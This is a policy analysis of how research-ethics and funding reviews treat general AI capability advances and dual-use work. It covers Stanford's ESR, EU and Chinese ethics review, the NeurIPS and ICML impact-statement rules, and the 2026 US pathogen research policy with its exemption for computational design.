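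It is less clear whether the panel would count a general increase in AI capability as a harm. None of the 14 kinds of risk from the first year covers it. The closest is harm to society, and the paper's example of that is job losses from automation. A panel member could still raise faster AI progress under that heading, and the original instructions told applicants to consider what happens when others build on their work. Capability advancement is therefore within the ESR's scope, but applicants and reviewers have to think of it themselves.

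The process also directs reviewers towards particular applications. Stanford HAI argues in its submission that it is better to review a technology in the setting where people will use it than on its own. This worked well for a proposed tool to diagnose certain cancers, because the panel could ask whether insurers would use the results to deny claims. A general training method has no single setting, so reviewers could study its effects in hospitals and schools and still miss the larger effect of making models more capable everywhere.

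Mitigation is also harder for a general method. A sensor's designer can keep the data on the user's device, but the inventors of a more efficient training method usually cannot make it work only for harmless models. Their main alternatives are to delay publication, withhold the details or abandon the project, and only abandoning it would keep them from using the method themselves.

A refusal might not stop the work either, because a determined team could carry on with funding from outside HAI. The founders cite this option when they answer concerns about academic freedom, but they accept that they would need to rethink this answer if many funders adopted similar reviews.

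### The European Union's appraisal of funded research

The European Union attaches ethical conditions to grants on a much larger scale through Horizon Europe, its main research funding programme. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), applicants complete a table of ethics issues, which has a category for AI, and consider potential misuse as an issue that cuts across the others. If they answer yes to any question, they must explain how they will deal with the issue. The European Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent ethics experts.

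Proposals with serious or complex issues, which can include potential misuse, go to a fuller assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. The experts may clear the project, attach conditions or ask for more information. If they withhold clearance after a second assessment, the EU cannot finance the project, so they have a firmer veto than Stanford's panel. The Commission can also check compliance during the research.

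The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) covers knowledge and methods as well as materials, so a project that produces only information is not exempt. Under the note, applicants should ask what would happen if their results "ended up in the wrong hands" and whether any risks would outlast the project. In one example, research into weaknesses in airport security could help airports protect themselves but could also help someone plan an attack.

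The Commission divides misuse between two reviews. Results that criminals or terrorists could adapt, or that could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, go to a security review. Other misuse, such as profiling that leads to discrimination, goes to the ethics review. To reduce the risk, applicants can use dummy data, restrict exports or publish only part of their results. Grant holders who breach the conditions may lose some or all of the money. UKRI, the main public research funder in the UK, also has a misuse policy, but its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* covers only those fields.

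The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) asks applicants additional questions about AI, including whether a system could harm society or the environment through its intended applications or "plausible alternative uses". Its examples of social harm include mass surveillance and effects on democracy and the labour market. An applicant who answers yes must justify the need for the technology and plan for risks during research, development and deployment, and afterwards. Serious cases may require a formal assessment of the algorithm's effects or of its effects on human rights.

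The guidance lets applicants who cannot yet identify the risks of an AI system describe how they will detect and assess them later, or explain why no such procedure is necessary. Later assessment suits exploratory research better than a single forecast would, provided someone checks that it takes place.

These rules protect individuals, minority groups, animals, the environment and the security of states. Applicants must also consider whether unauthorised disclosure could damage the interests of the EU or its members. A reviewer could therefore object to a publication because it would help a foreign rival, even if it would harm no identifiable person.

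The questions on AI still depend on uses that an applicant can foresee. The inventor of a better training method could answer yes to almost every question, because the method has so many plausible alternative uses. The inventor of a trivial improvement could do the same, so the answers would not help a reviewer tell the two apart. To do that, the Commission would need to ask how much the method improves performance, how widely it applies and whether the improvement grows with computing power. A labour market assessment might capture some of the consequences, but only if the applicant connected a general technical gain to the jobs that later systems could automate.

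### China's ethics review measures

China's ethics review rules apply whether or not a project has a grant. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* in 2023, and they took effect that December. They make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. They cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as other projects that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. They can therefore cover a company that trains a model with its own money, which would usually be outside both the Common Rule and Horizon Europe.

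Organisations in fields such as AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. For some projects, the committee's approval is not enough, and a government authority arranges for outside experts to review the decision. The measures list seven kinds of research that need this second review, three of which concern AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
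- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health

The first and third categories mainly protect users and people nearby. The second could protect the public from manipulation, but it also protects the state's control over political discussion. A system that spread false rumours and one that helped citizens organise a petition might both be able to mobilise opinion.

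In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited public comment on draft ethics measures specifically for AI. The draft provided for specialised centres that could carry out reviews for other organisations, which would help small companies that lack the expertise to run a committee.

The public opinion category comes closer to addressing capability than anything in the Stanford or EU guidance, because it depends on what a system can do and not only on what its developers intend. But it covers only one ability, a politically sensitive one. A method that made models better at mathematics, programming and planning would not fall under the 2023 list unless its developers were building one of the three kinds of system. Their committee could still consider the method's wider effects under the general clause on public order or sustainable development, but it is part of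 the organisation that wants to use the method.

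## Impact statements at machine learning conferences

Companies that fund their own research avoid reviews tied to grants, but many still publish at academic conferences, where organisers can ask about work that no outside reviewer has seen. Two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tell authors to consider how their work could affect society. But both let researchers who develop general-purpose methods say very little about those effects.

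### From a proposal to a checklist

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect computing papers to discuss possible harms as well as benefits. According to a passage from the proposal's proponents quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog, reviewers would judge how rigorously authors disclosed the effects, not the effects themselves. A reviewer could therefore fault a face recognition paper for failing to discuss surveillance, but could not reject it for making surveillance easier.

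In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a section on the work's possible consequences for society, both positive and negative. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. If a paper was very theoretical, researchers could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper because of that section alone. Unlike an IRB, NeurIPS asked about research without human subjects and about later uses of the results. The requirement covered new training methods as well as applications such as face recognition systems.

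NeurIPS kept the separate impact statement for one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the programme chairs, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The chairs moved the subject into a checklist that also covers reproducibility, limitations and research ethics, and built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues (2022) note that the new version of the impact statement focused on negative effects, and that NeurIPS now encouraged authors to discuss them but did not require it.

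NeurIPS did not count the 2020 impact statement towards the page limit, but from 2021 it counted any discussion of impact in the paper. The chairs added a ninth page to make room and encouraged authors to use it for effects on society, though authors could use it for more results instead. NeurIPS still requires no separate section under its 2026 rules. Authors must complete the checklist, and the conference rejects papers that leave it out, but it does not usually reject a paper because an author answered "no" to a question.

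### The direct-path test

In the tenth checklist item of its 2026 guidelines, on broader impacts, NeurIPS asks authors whether they discussed potential negative effects on society, if appropriate for the paper. Its examples include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and threats to privacy or security. NeurIPS then narrows the request because many papers will be foundational research with no particular application. It asks authors to point out "a direct path to any negative applications" if they see one.

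For example, researchers who improve the quality of generative models might point out that people could use the method to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" do not need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

The same test and examples appear in the paper template, which *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces with its authors' answers. The template is slightly more demanding in other respects. It covers positive effects as well as negative ones, and authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why.

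An optimization algorithm adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Nearly all neural networks learn this way, so a better algorithm is a clear case of capability advancement. NeurIPS does not use that term, and its example concerns only deepfakes, but an author deciding whether to discuss a general speed-up in training will find almost the same case in the guidelines, which say that no discussion is needed.

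The test requires less of authors as their methods become more general, because a method with many uses has a longer path to each one than a tool has to its single harmful use. The Transformer's inventors presented it at this conference as a method for machine translation. Under the current guidelines, they might have discussed the harm from mistranslated documents, but they would not have needed to discuss what the design could do for later language models.

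There is still a good case for the test. Without it, every optimization paper could include the same sentence saying that the method might speed up the training of harmful models along with all others. Readers would learn nothing from that sentence, and authors would come to treat the question as a formality. Authors also have no special knowledge of what other people will train. But they do know how much their own method improves training, since that is usually the paper's main result, and the test excuses them from discussing the significance of an improvement they have already measured.

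The NeurIPS guidelines mention efficiency only as a benefit, listing "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to reduce harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* counts such gains as a possible danger. More efficient training saves energy and lets small research groups compete with large companies, but it also lets everyone, including people with bad intentions, train a stronger model on the same budget.

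Under another checklist item, authors who release a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse should describe their safeguards, such as restrictions on access. Authors who publish only a method can answer that the item does not apply. Yet NeurIPS also expects them to make their results reproducible and suggests that they fully describe any new model design. A paper can therefore give competitors and malicious users the information they need to build a model without its authors having to describe any safeguards.

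*AgentFugue* shows how careful authors can answer the questions without treating capability advancement itself as a danger. The paper presents a system that lets several AI agents work on one problem and consult notes on each other's progress. On a sample from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, a DeepSeek model scored 56.2% alone and 71.2% in a team of two. Hu and colleagues describe such teamwork as a distinct source of capability gains. In their checklist answer, they name two dangers, misuse through coordinated evidence gathering and the spread of mistakes between agents, and suggest access controls and monitoring. They list more capable assistants as a benefit but do not list more capable AI agents in general as a danger.

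### ICML's standard sentence

ICML is stricter than NeurIPS in that it requires an impact statement in every paper. The statement covers ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and it does not count towards the page limit. But ICML's 2026 call for papers includes a ready-made statement that authors can use word for word when the expected effects are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". In it, authors state that their paper aims to advance the field and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

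Greater capability is probably the best established effect of advancing machine learning, so it closely fits the condition for using ICML's two-sentence statement. A NeurIPS author can leave the subject out, while an ICML author has to acknowledge that consequences exist but need not name any. Readers learn little more from the ICML paper, since the same two sentences could appear in a paper on a trivial improvement or on an advance as important as the Transformer.

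ICML warns authors that their statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. That might embarrass an author who used the standard text for a surveillance tool. The warning gives authors less incentive to write more than the standard text when their paper presents a general training method, since reviewers have little reason to flag such a paper.

ICML's *Research Ethics* sets a slightly different scope. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, applications or data, but risks may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research when they arise from general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". TMLR, a machine learning journal, similarly expects authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation". Using a better training method to train better models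 is foreseeable, so on a strict reading ICML's guidance would leave capability advancement in scope, but the standard text gives authors an easy way to avoid discussing it.

Reviewers treat advances in capabilities as a merit. When they judge a paper's significance, ICML tells them to ask whether it advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning" and whether others are likely to build on it. A separate question covers potential negative effects on society, without mentioning capabilities. The imbalance resembles the one in the Common Rule, but at a conference it also affects how authors write. They have a strong incentive to stress in the introduction how widely their method applies, but they can leave this out of the impact statement.

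### How researchers think about consequences

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities for 30 to 45 minutes each about the unintended consequences of their work. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. Nine worked mainly on AI, and nine had released a system as a public product or as part of one. The researchers generally said that considering consequences was important, but few did so in practice, and none of the usual steps in a project called for it.

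They gave two main reasons: they had no formal method or guidelines for anticipating consequences, and academic life rewarded fast progress and frequent publication. A checklist partly addresses the first problem by supplying examples. It does little about the second, since an author can complete it in the last hour before a deadline.

The sample was small, and the interviewers chose only people whose applied research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. People who work on optimization or network design are further removed from users and might think about consequences even less, but the study cannot show whether they do.

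Do and colleagues also discuss the term "unintended consequences", which covers both effects that researchers foresaw and effects that nobody expected. They cite other scholars' warning that the term can help people avoid responsibility for foreseeable results. The word "speculative" in a conference's guidance can have the same effect. It fits a guess about which criminal will use an algorithm, but an author might also apply it to a general performance gain that the experiments have already demonstrated.

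Required statements are not always useful. Prunkl and colleagues report that several reviewers in 2020 complained on social media about the quality of the statements. They also describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list environmental, health and social risks in their grant applications. Very few applicants discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

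If the same pattern holds in machine learning, deleting the direct-path test would not by itself produce good forecasts of capability advancement. Authors would also need to be asked a specific question, and perhaps need help from people who study how methods spread. Researchers could perhaps track the effect of such a change with methods already used in computer security. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced how ethics practices developed in that field by combining the rules and review forms of four leading conferences with 20 interviews and a search of papers published from 2000 to 2024.

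### Flags and rejections

Ethics review at NeurIPS starts when an ordinary reviewer or an area chair, who oversees a group of papers, flags a submission. Ethics reviewers then comment on it, and the authors can respond. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is. ICML follows the same arrangement.

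NeurIPS rarely rejects papers after ethics review. In 2020 it sent only papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Of those 13 papers, it rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that a much larger review the next year led to eight conditional acceptances and one rejection in the main programme. The chairs rejected that paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. The separate datasets track rejected another paper, partly on ethical grounds.

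NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) give the number of flags in later years, though not the number of rejections.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main programme) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |

Ethics flags often lead to no further action. NeurIPS (2022) found that 31 of 81 flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks had confirmed ethical issues. At the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review, and the ethics committee recommended rejecting four (ACL, *2024Q3 Reports*, 2024).

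The flags tend to concern data and particular applications. In 2023 reviewers flagged 11.0% of NeurIPS papers on datasets and benchmarks, compared with 3.2% in the main programme. They flagged 76 main programme submissions, or about 0.6%, for inappropriate potential applications and impact. The 2026 review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including privacy, discrimination, human rights and environmental impact. A reviewer worried that a paper would advance AI capabilities would have to put that concern under "safety and security".

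Reviewers also disagree about which papers to flag for ethics review. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a paper's chance of ethics review still depended heavily on who read it.

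The ethics specialists also disagreed on about 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews, and both saw no issue in about 35%. The questions were mostly about data, privacy and visible applications. Judgments about the long-term effect of a training method would probably vary more.

Bengio and colleagues could use keyword searches, such as for the names of withdrawn datasets or terms for generating faces and voices, to find some of the papers reviewers had missed. Such searches would be much less useful for capability advancement, because most machine learning papers claim to improve on earlier methods.

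### Why the organisers keep the requirement light

NeurIPS wanted to burden authors as little as possible and to reward them for being open about harm. Authors who expect reviewers to reject a paper for admitting harm will leave the admission out. The 2021 chairs described ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive", and NeurIPS has since told its ethics reviewers that the process is not disciplinary. It reserves rejection for gross violations of its code of ethics. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* adds that the line between ethical and unethical work is sometimes unclear, so it is better for authors to discuss the issues openly.

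Prunkl and colleagues also warn that a short impact statement may give readers a false sense of security, or suggest that anyone can predict a technology's effects in a few paragraphs. They add that researchers who find the exercise pointless may come to resent the whole subject of responsible research.

The number of submissions also limits what ethics review can cover. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. In 2024 the conference had 377 ethics reviewers and asked each to review up to five papers. That allowed at most 1,885 reviews for 958 flagged papers, slightly fewer than two per paper. If reviewers had also flagged every general-purpose method, there would have been too few ethics reviewers to handle the load.

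These are good reasons to treat authors' answers leniently and to limit full ethics reviews, but weaker reasons to tell authors to skip a topic. NeurIPS could ask whether a method makes AI systems more capable in general, and by how much, without sending authors who answer "yes" to an ethics reviewer. The answers would at least give policymakers a record of what researchers expected. It is uncertain whether anyone would use that record, and authors might exaggerate their gains in it, as they do elsewhere.

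### Review after the work is finished

Authors have usually completed the research by the time they submit a paper to a conference. An ethics reviewer can see the actual results and ask for a longer discussion, another experiment or limits on the release of data, but cannot change the choices that shaped the project. Stanford's ESR can influence those choices because it comes before funding.

The work may also be public already, because both conferences allow authors to post their papers online before or during review. ICML 2026 set a submission deadline of 28 January and planned to announce decisions on 30 April, so a paper posted on the deadline could circulate for three months before the programme chairs decided. If they rejected it, the conference would not publish the paper, but anyone who had read it could still use the method.

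Security flaws are a partial exception. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a vulnerability in a system should follow its owner's procedure for responsible disclosure, which typically gives the owner time to make repairs before the details are published. The 2021 ethics review found that some authors had described attacks on publicly deployed systems without adequately informing the organisations concerned. This kind of disclosure does not suit a general training method, which has no single owner to warn and no flaw to repair.

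If the authors work for a company, that company can keep using the method after a rejection, and its publication rules, not the conference's, determine whether outsiders ever see a paper.

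## US pathogen research policy and its exemption for computational work

Reviewers of dangerous pathogen research in the United States must consider how other people might misuse the results, which ethics boards do not consider under the Common Rule. They have had this duty since 2012, at first only for experiments on a short list of microbes and toxins. A policy from July 2026 extends it to disease-causing agents in general and bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The ban does not cover purely computational (in silico) research, even when it produces a design for a new agent.

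### From a list of agents to a ban

The 2012 policy applied to federal agencies and the 2014 policy to research institutions. Both covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office. Institutions could review other projects for possible misuse, but without federal oversight. A list of agents is easy to apply because researchers know which organism they are working with, but it leaves out any organism not on it, however dangerous an experiment might make that organism.

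In 2017 the government added a framework for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with a panel at the health department to review proposals. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Reason argues that the panel should also have reviewed coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had supported. That example is contested, but the small number of reviews suggests that a panel with a wide remit can still have little to review if agencies send it few projects.

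In October 2022, *The New York Times* reported that the government's biosecurity advisers had discussed software that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the three earlier policies. One of its aims was to reduce the risk that someone would use the knowledge or information from a project to do harm, so it covered knowledge diffusion. However, it addressed computational work in a section on research outside its scope. There the government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or of a novel agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and plan how to share the results and datasets.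 This advice applied regardless of who funded the research, but it was voluntary. The word "directly" also limited it in much the same way as the direct-path test at NeurIPS.

At least one institution, the Van Andel Institute, a biomedical institute in Michigan, followed the advice. Its *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) allowed scientists to run computational studies of about 95 listed agents and toxins without approval unless they could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a new toxin. In that case they needed permission from a vice president and had to report on the project every year. The vice president aimed to reply within 60 days and could set conditions on how they shared results and data.

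The Van Andel rules are evidence that an institution can write a workable procedure for computational research. They don't show whether its reviewers would judge the risks well, or how many other institutions did the same. Because the procedure starts from a list of agents, a general biology model might never reach the vice president if its developers did not aim it at a listed agent.

The 2024 policy did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, often to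 predict how it might evolve or to design vaccines.

The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. In the meantime, funders paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits and reviews

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces lists of agents with risk-based definitions and sorts federally funded research into four groups.

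| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research: it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research: it could potentially result in one of the seven outcomes | Allowed after an independent federal panel has reviewed it |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
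| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's oversight |

The seven outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life)
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
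3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research with an outcome on this list qualifies only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or trade losses that damage farming. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh these consequences against the possible benefit of new medical countermeasures.

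Review begins with the lead researcher, who must decide before applying for funding whether the project fits either gain-of-function definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution do an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. If a federal agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, including changes to keep the experiments from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

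The agency passes these documents to a single government-wide review panel. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days in an emergency or for urgent national security work. The agency then makes the decision. The panel's members must have expertise in fields including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The list does not include AI or computational biology, although the panel can add other fields.

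The duty to review continues after the grant. The institution's committee checks the plan at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. These requirements address a weakness of most ethics review, which ends before anyone has seen the results. The government can withdraw current funding and bar an offender from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Each year, the panel can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared to be outside the definitions.

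Most of this system does not exist yet. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the panel. One part of the policy gives them 120 days to publish guidance, until 17 November, while another gives them 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy under future changes and showed no NIH guidance on it. As of early December, neither the guidance nor the panel had appeared publicly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. So far the policy has prolonged a pause, and it is still unclear how reviewers will apply the definitions.

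### The exemption for computational work

The policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify an agent in a way that fits either gain-of-function definition, even if the design came from a computer. Research that remains "purely computational" is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption covers the development of models and software and their use "to design novel forms of biological agents".

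Purely computational work is not prohibited, and it probably doesn't need the panel review that the policy requires for some laboratory work. Both gain-of-function definitions require research "with a biological agent", which means a microorganism, a toxin, other infectious material or a component of these that can cause harm. A computer file containing a genetic sequence can't infect anyone, so a project that produces only the file is probably outside both definitions. The government counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, so a computational biologist still has to check a project against the definitions, but will normally conclude that neither applies.

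The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the research and where. A federally funded team in the United States may design a novel agent on a computer, but a laboratory in a country of concern would be ineligible for federal funding even to build a harmless model of crop growth.

The government doesn't explain the exemption in the policy, but there is a good case for it. A design can't harm anyone until someone makes it, many designs would not work, and laboratories are easier to inspect than computers. The exemption also protects a field the government wants to promote. In November 2025 the government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and biotechnology is one of the programme's priorities, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

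The weakness of this case is that reviewing the laboratory stage only controls people who apply for permission to use a laboratory. If an American scientist publishes a design and then seeks a grant to build it, the panel can stop the grant, but not a reader in another country who downloads the design and never applies for anything. Knowledge spreads at publication, before the policy requires a review.

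Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government no longer encourages institutions to review in silico (computational) research. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives this group no power to approve, delay or reject a project, although Nextgov describes it as an oversight body.

NIH (2026) summarizes a draft policy that would extend its laboratory safety oversight from genetically modified material to a wider range of biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in humans. But the draft applies to research "in laboratory settings", so it would not bring computational design under review either.

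### Private money and unlikely outcomes

The ban applies to federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take new legislation. The government has asked a working group to explore options for privately funded work.

The policy partly covers private research. A university that receives federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous projects funded by other sources and report them to its main federal funder every year. The government encourages the university to assess those projects' risks and benefits but does not require it. Under the stricter 2024 policy, agencies with the legal authority were supposed to make institutions confirm that they reviewed such projects and had plans to reduce the risks. Institutions with no federal money fall outside both policies. Under the new one, though, a company that ignores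 the government's advice may find it harder to win federal grants and contracts later. That gives a small biotechnology firm hoping for a government contract a real reason to follow the advice, but it is a weak incentive for a company with plenty of private investment.

The policy does not cover a company that trains a biological AI model with its own money, both because the work is computational and because it is privately funded. Ending the computational exemption would still leave the company's work unreviewed unless Congress also extended the rules to private research.

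The policy also sets a minimum probability. Under the government's definition, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The definition excludes experiments where experts think the outcome is possible but "highly unlikely".

Some minimum threshold is necessary, because almost any work with a virus could conceivably make it more dangerous. But this threshold is based only on probability. Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a pathogen that would kill 10 million people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of producing one that would kill 1,000. The first has an expected death toll of 1,000, ten times that of the second, yet experts could reasonably call its bad outcome highly unlikely and exclude the experiment.

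The duty to keep checking reduces this problem, since a researcher who gets a surprising result has to stop and report it. That helps much more with a virus in a sealed laboratory than it would with information the researcher had already shared.

It is also unclear how widely the minimum applies. The government defines the phrase "has the potential", but its definition of potential gain-of-function research uses "could potentially result in" instead. A cautious university might conclude that the second phrase has no minimum and send the panel every project with even a remote possibility of such a result.

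### Information as a harm

Despite these limits, the policy treats information as a possible source of harm. The U.S. Government states that significant negative societal consequences "could include an information hazard", meaning a risk from the spread of true information. Researchers must consider informational risks, along with biological and physical ones, when they classify a project. Their plans for reducing risk can include cybersecurity, limits on technology transfer and warning journal publishers before submitting a paper.

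The new panel's review is much broader than review under the Common Rule. The panel could advise against funding an experiment because others would learn from the results how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The panel would consider what readers might learn from a finding only if it came from work with a biological agent. If a laboratory experiment and a computer model both identified the same change that would help a virus evade a vaccine, the laboratory team would need a review, partly because of what readers might learn, but the modelling team could publish the finding without one. Laboratory evidence is usually more reliable, and so more useful to an attacker, but that difference shrinks as models improve, and the exemption applies however accurate the model is.

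Even for laboratory work, the policy's control over publication is fairly weak. Funding conditions can require a researcher to manage information, and institutions must avoid releasing material that compromises national security. But the government only suggests that journals consider a stricter review of papers on potential gain-of-function research. The policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page that summarises the policy. The policy also leaves export controls in place. The Dutch government relied on this kind of law when it required a licence for bird flu papers.

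### Objections from scientists

Most public criticism of the policy has been that it covers too much, not that it leaves out computation. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties high, and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It expects the ban to make the country less prepared for outbreaks.

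The policy bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, but experiments that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome can go ahead after review. The government gives no probability to separate the two categories. The definition of a risk mitigation plan is also confusing. Researchers must write such a plan for potential gain-of-function research, but according to the definition it is not a plan for how to allow that research.

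The definition of a biological agent is also very broad and includes any microorganism that can cause disease in a "living organism". A virus that infects only bacteria meets this definition, so only the separate condition on harm to society keeps most research on such viruses out of the review process. That condition depends on a forecast, and universities may reach different ones.

In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, an article for *Science*, Reardon (2026) reported two specialists' reactions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, said the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. His view carries particular weight because he has long argued for stricter controls. He had given the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the earlier guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).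 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the new policy was intended to "put a chill" on all research related to infectious disease.

The paused projects give some support to the criticism that the policy is too broad. Huxiu notes that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. But officials chose those projects under the 2025 order, whose vague wording allowed such broad choices. The new definitions did not exist yet, so the pauses don't show how the panel will decide.

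Other critics doubt that a ban is the right tool. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. For laboratory work, the government could answer that a single independent panel replaces agencies that reviewed research they wanted to fund. It has no similar answer for computational work, where the policy leaves open a gap that is easier to identify.

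The new duties may also burden institutions that do little dangerous research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that institutions with federal life sciences funding must set up a review committee and appoint a contact person, and that institutions and their researchers must both attest that proposals fall outside the ban. A scientist who is unsure whether a laboratory experiment could lead to a five-year exclusion has a reason to do more of the work by computer, where the rule is clear. This might reduce accidents, but it would also move work to the part of the field with the least review.

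### AI models of biology

Biological AI models learn patterns from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and can then predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. This ability helps scientists design medicines but could also help someone design a toxin, so the exemption for computational work matters more as the models improve.

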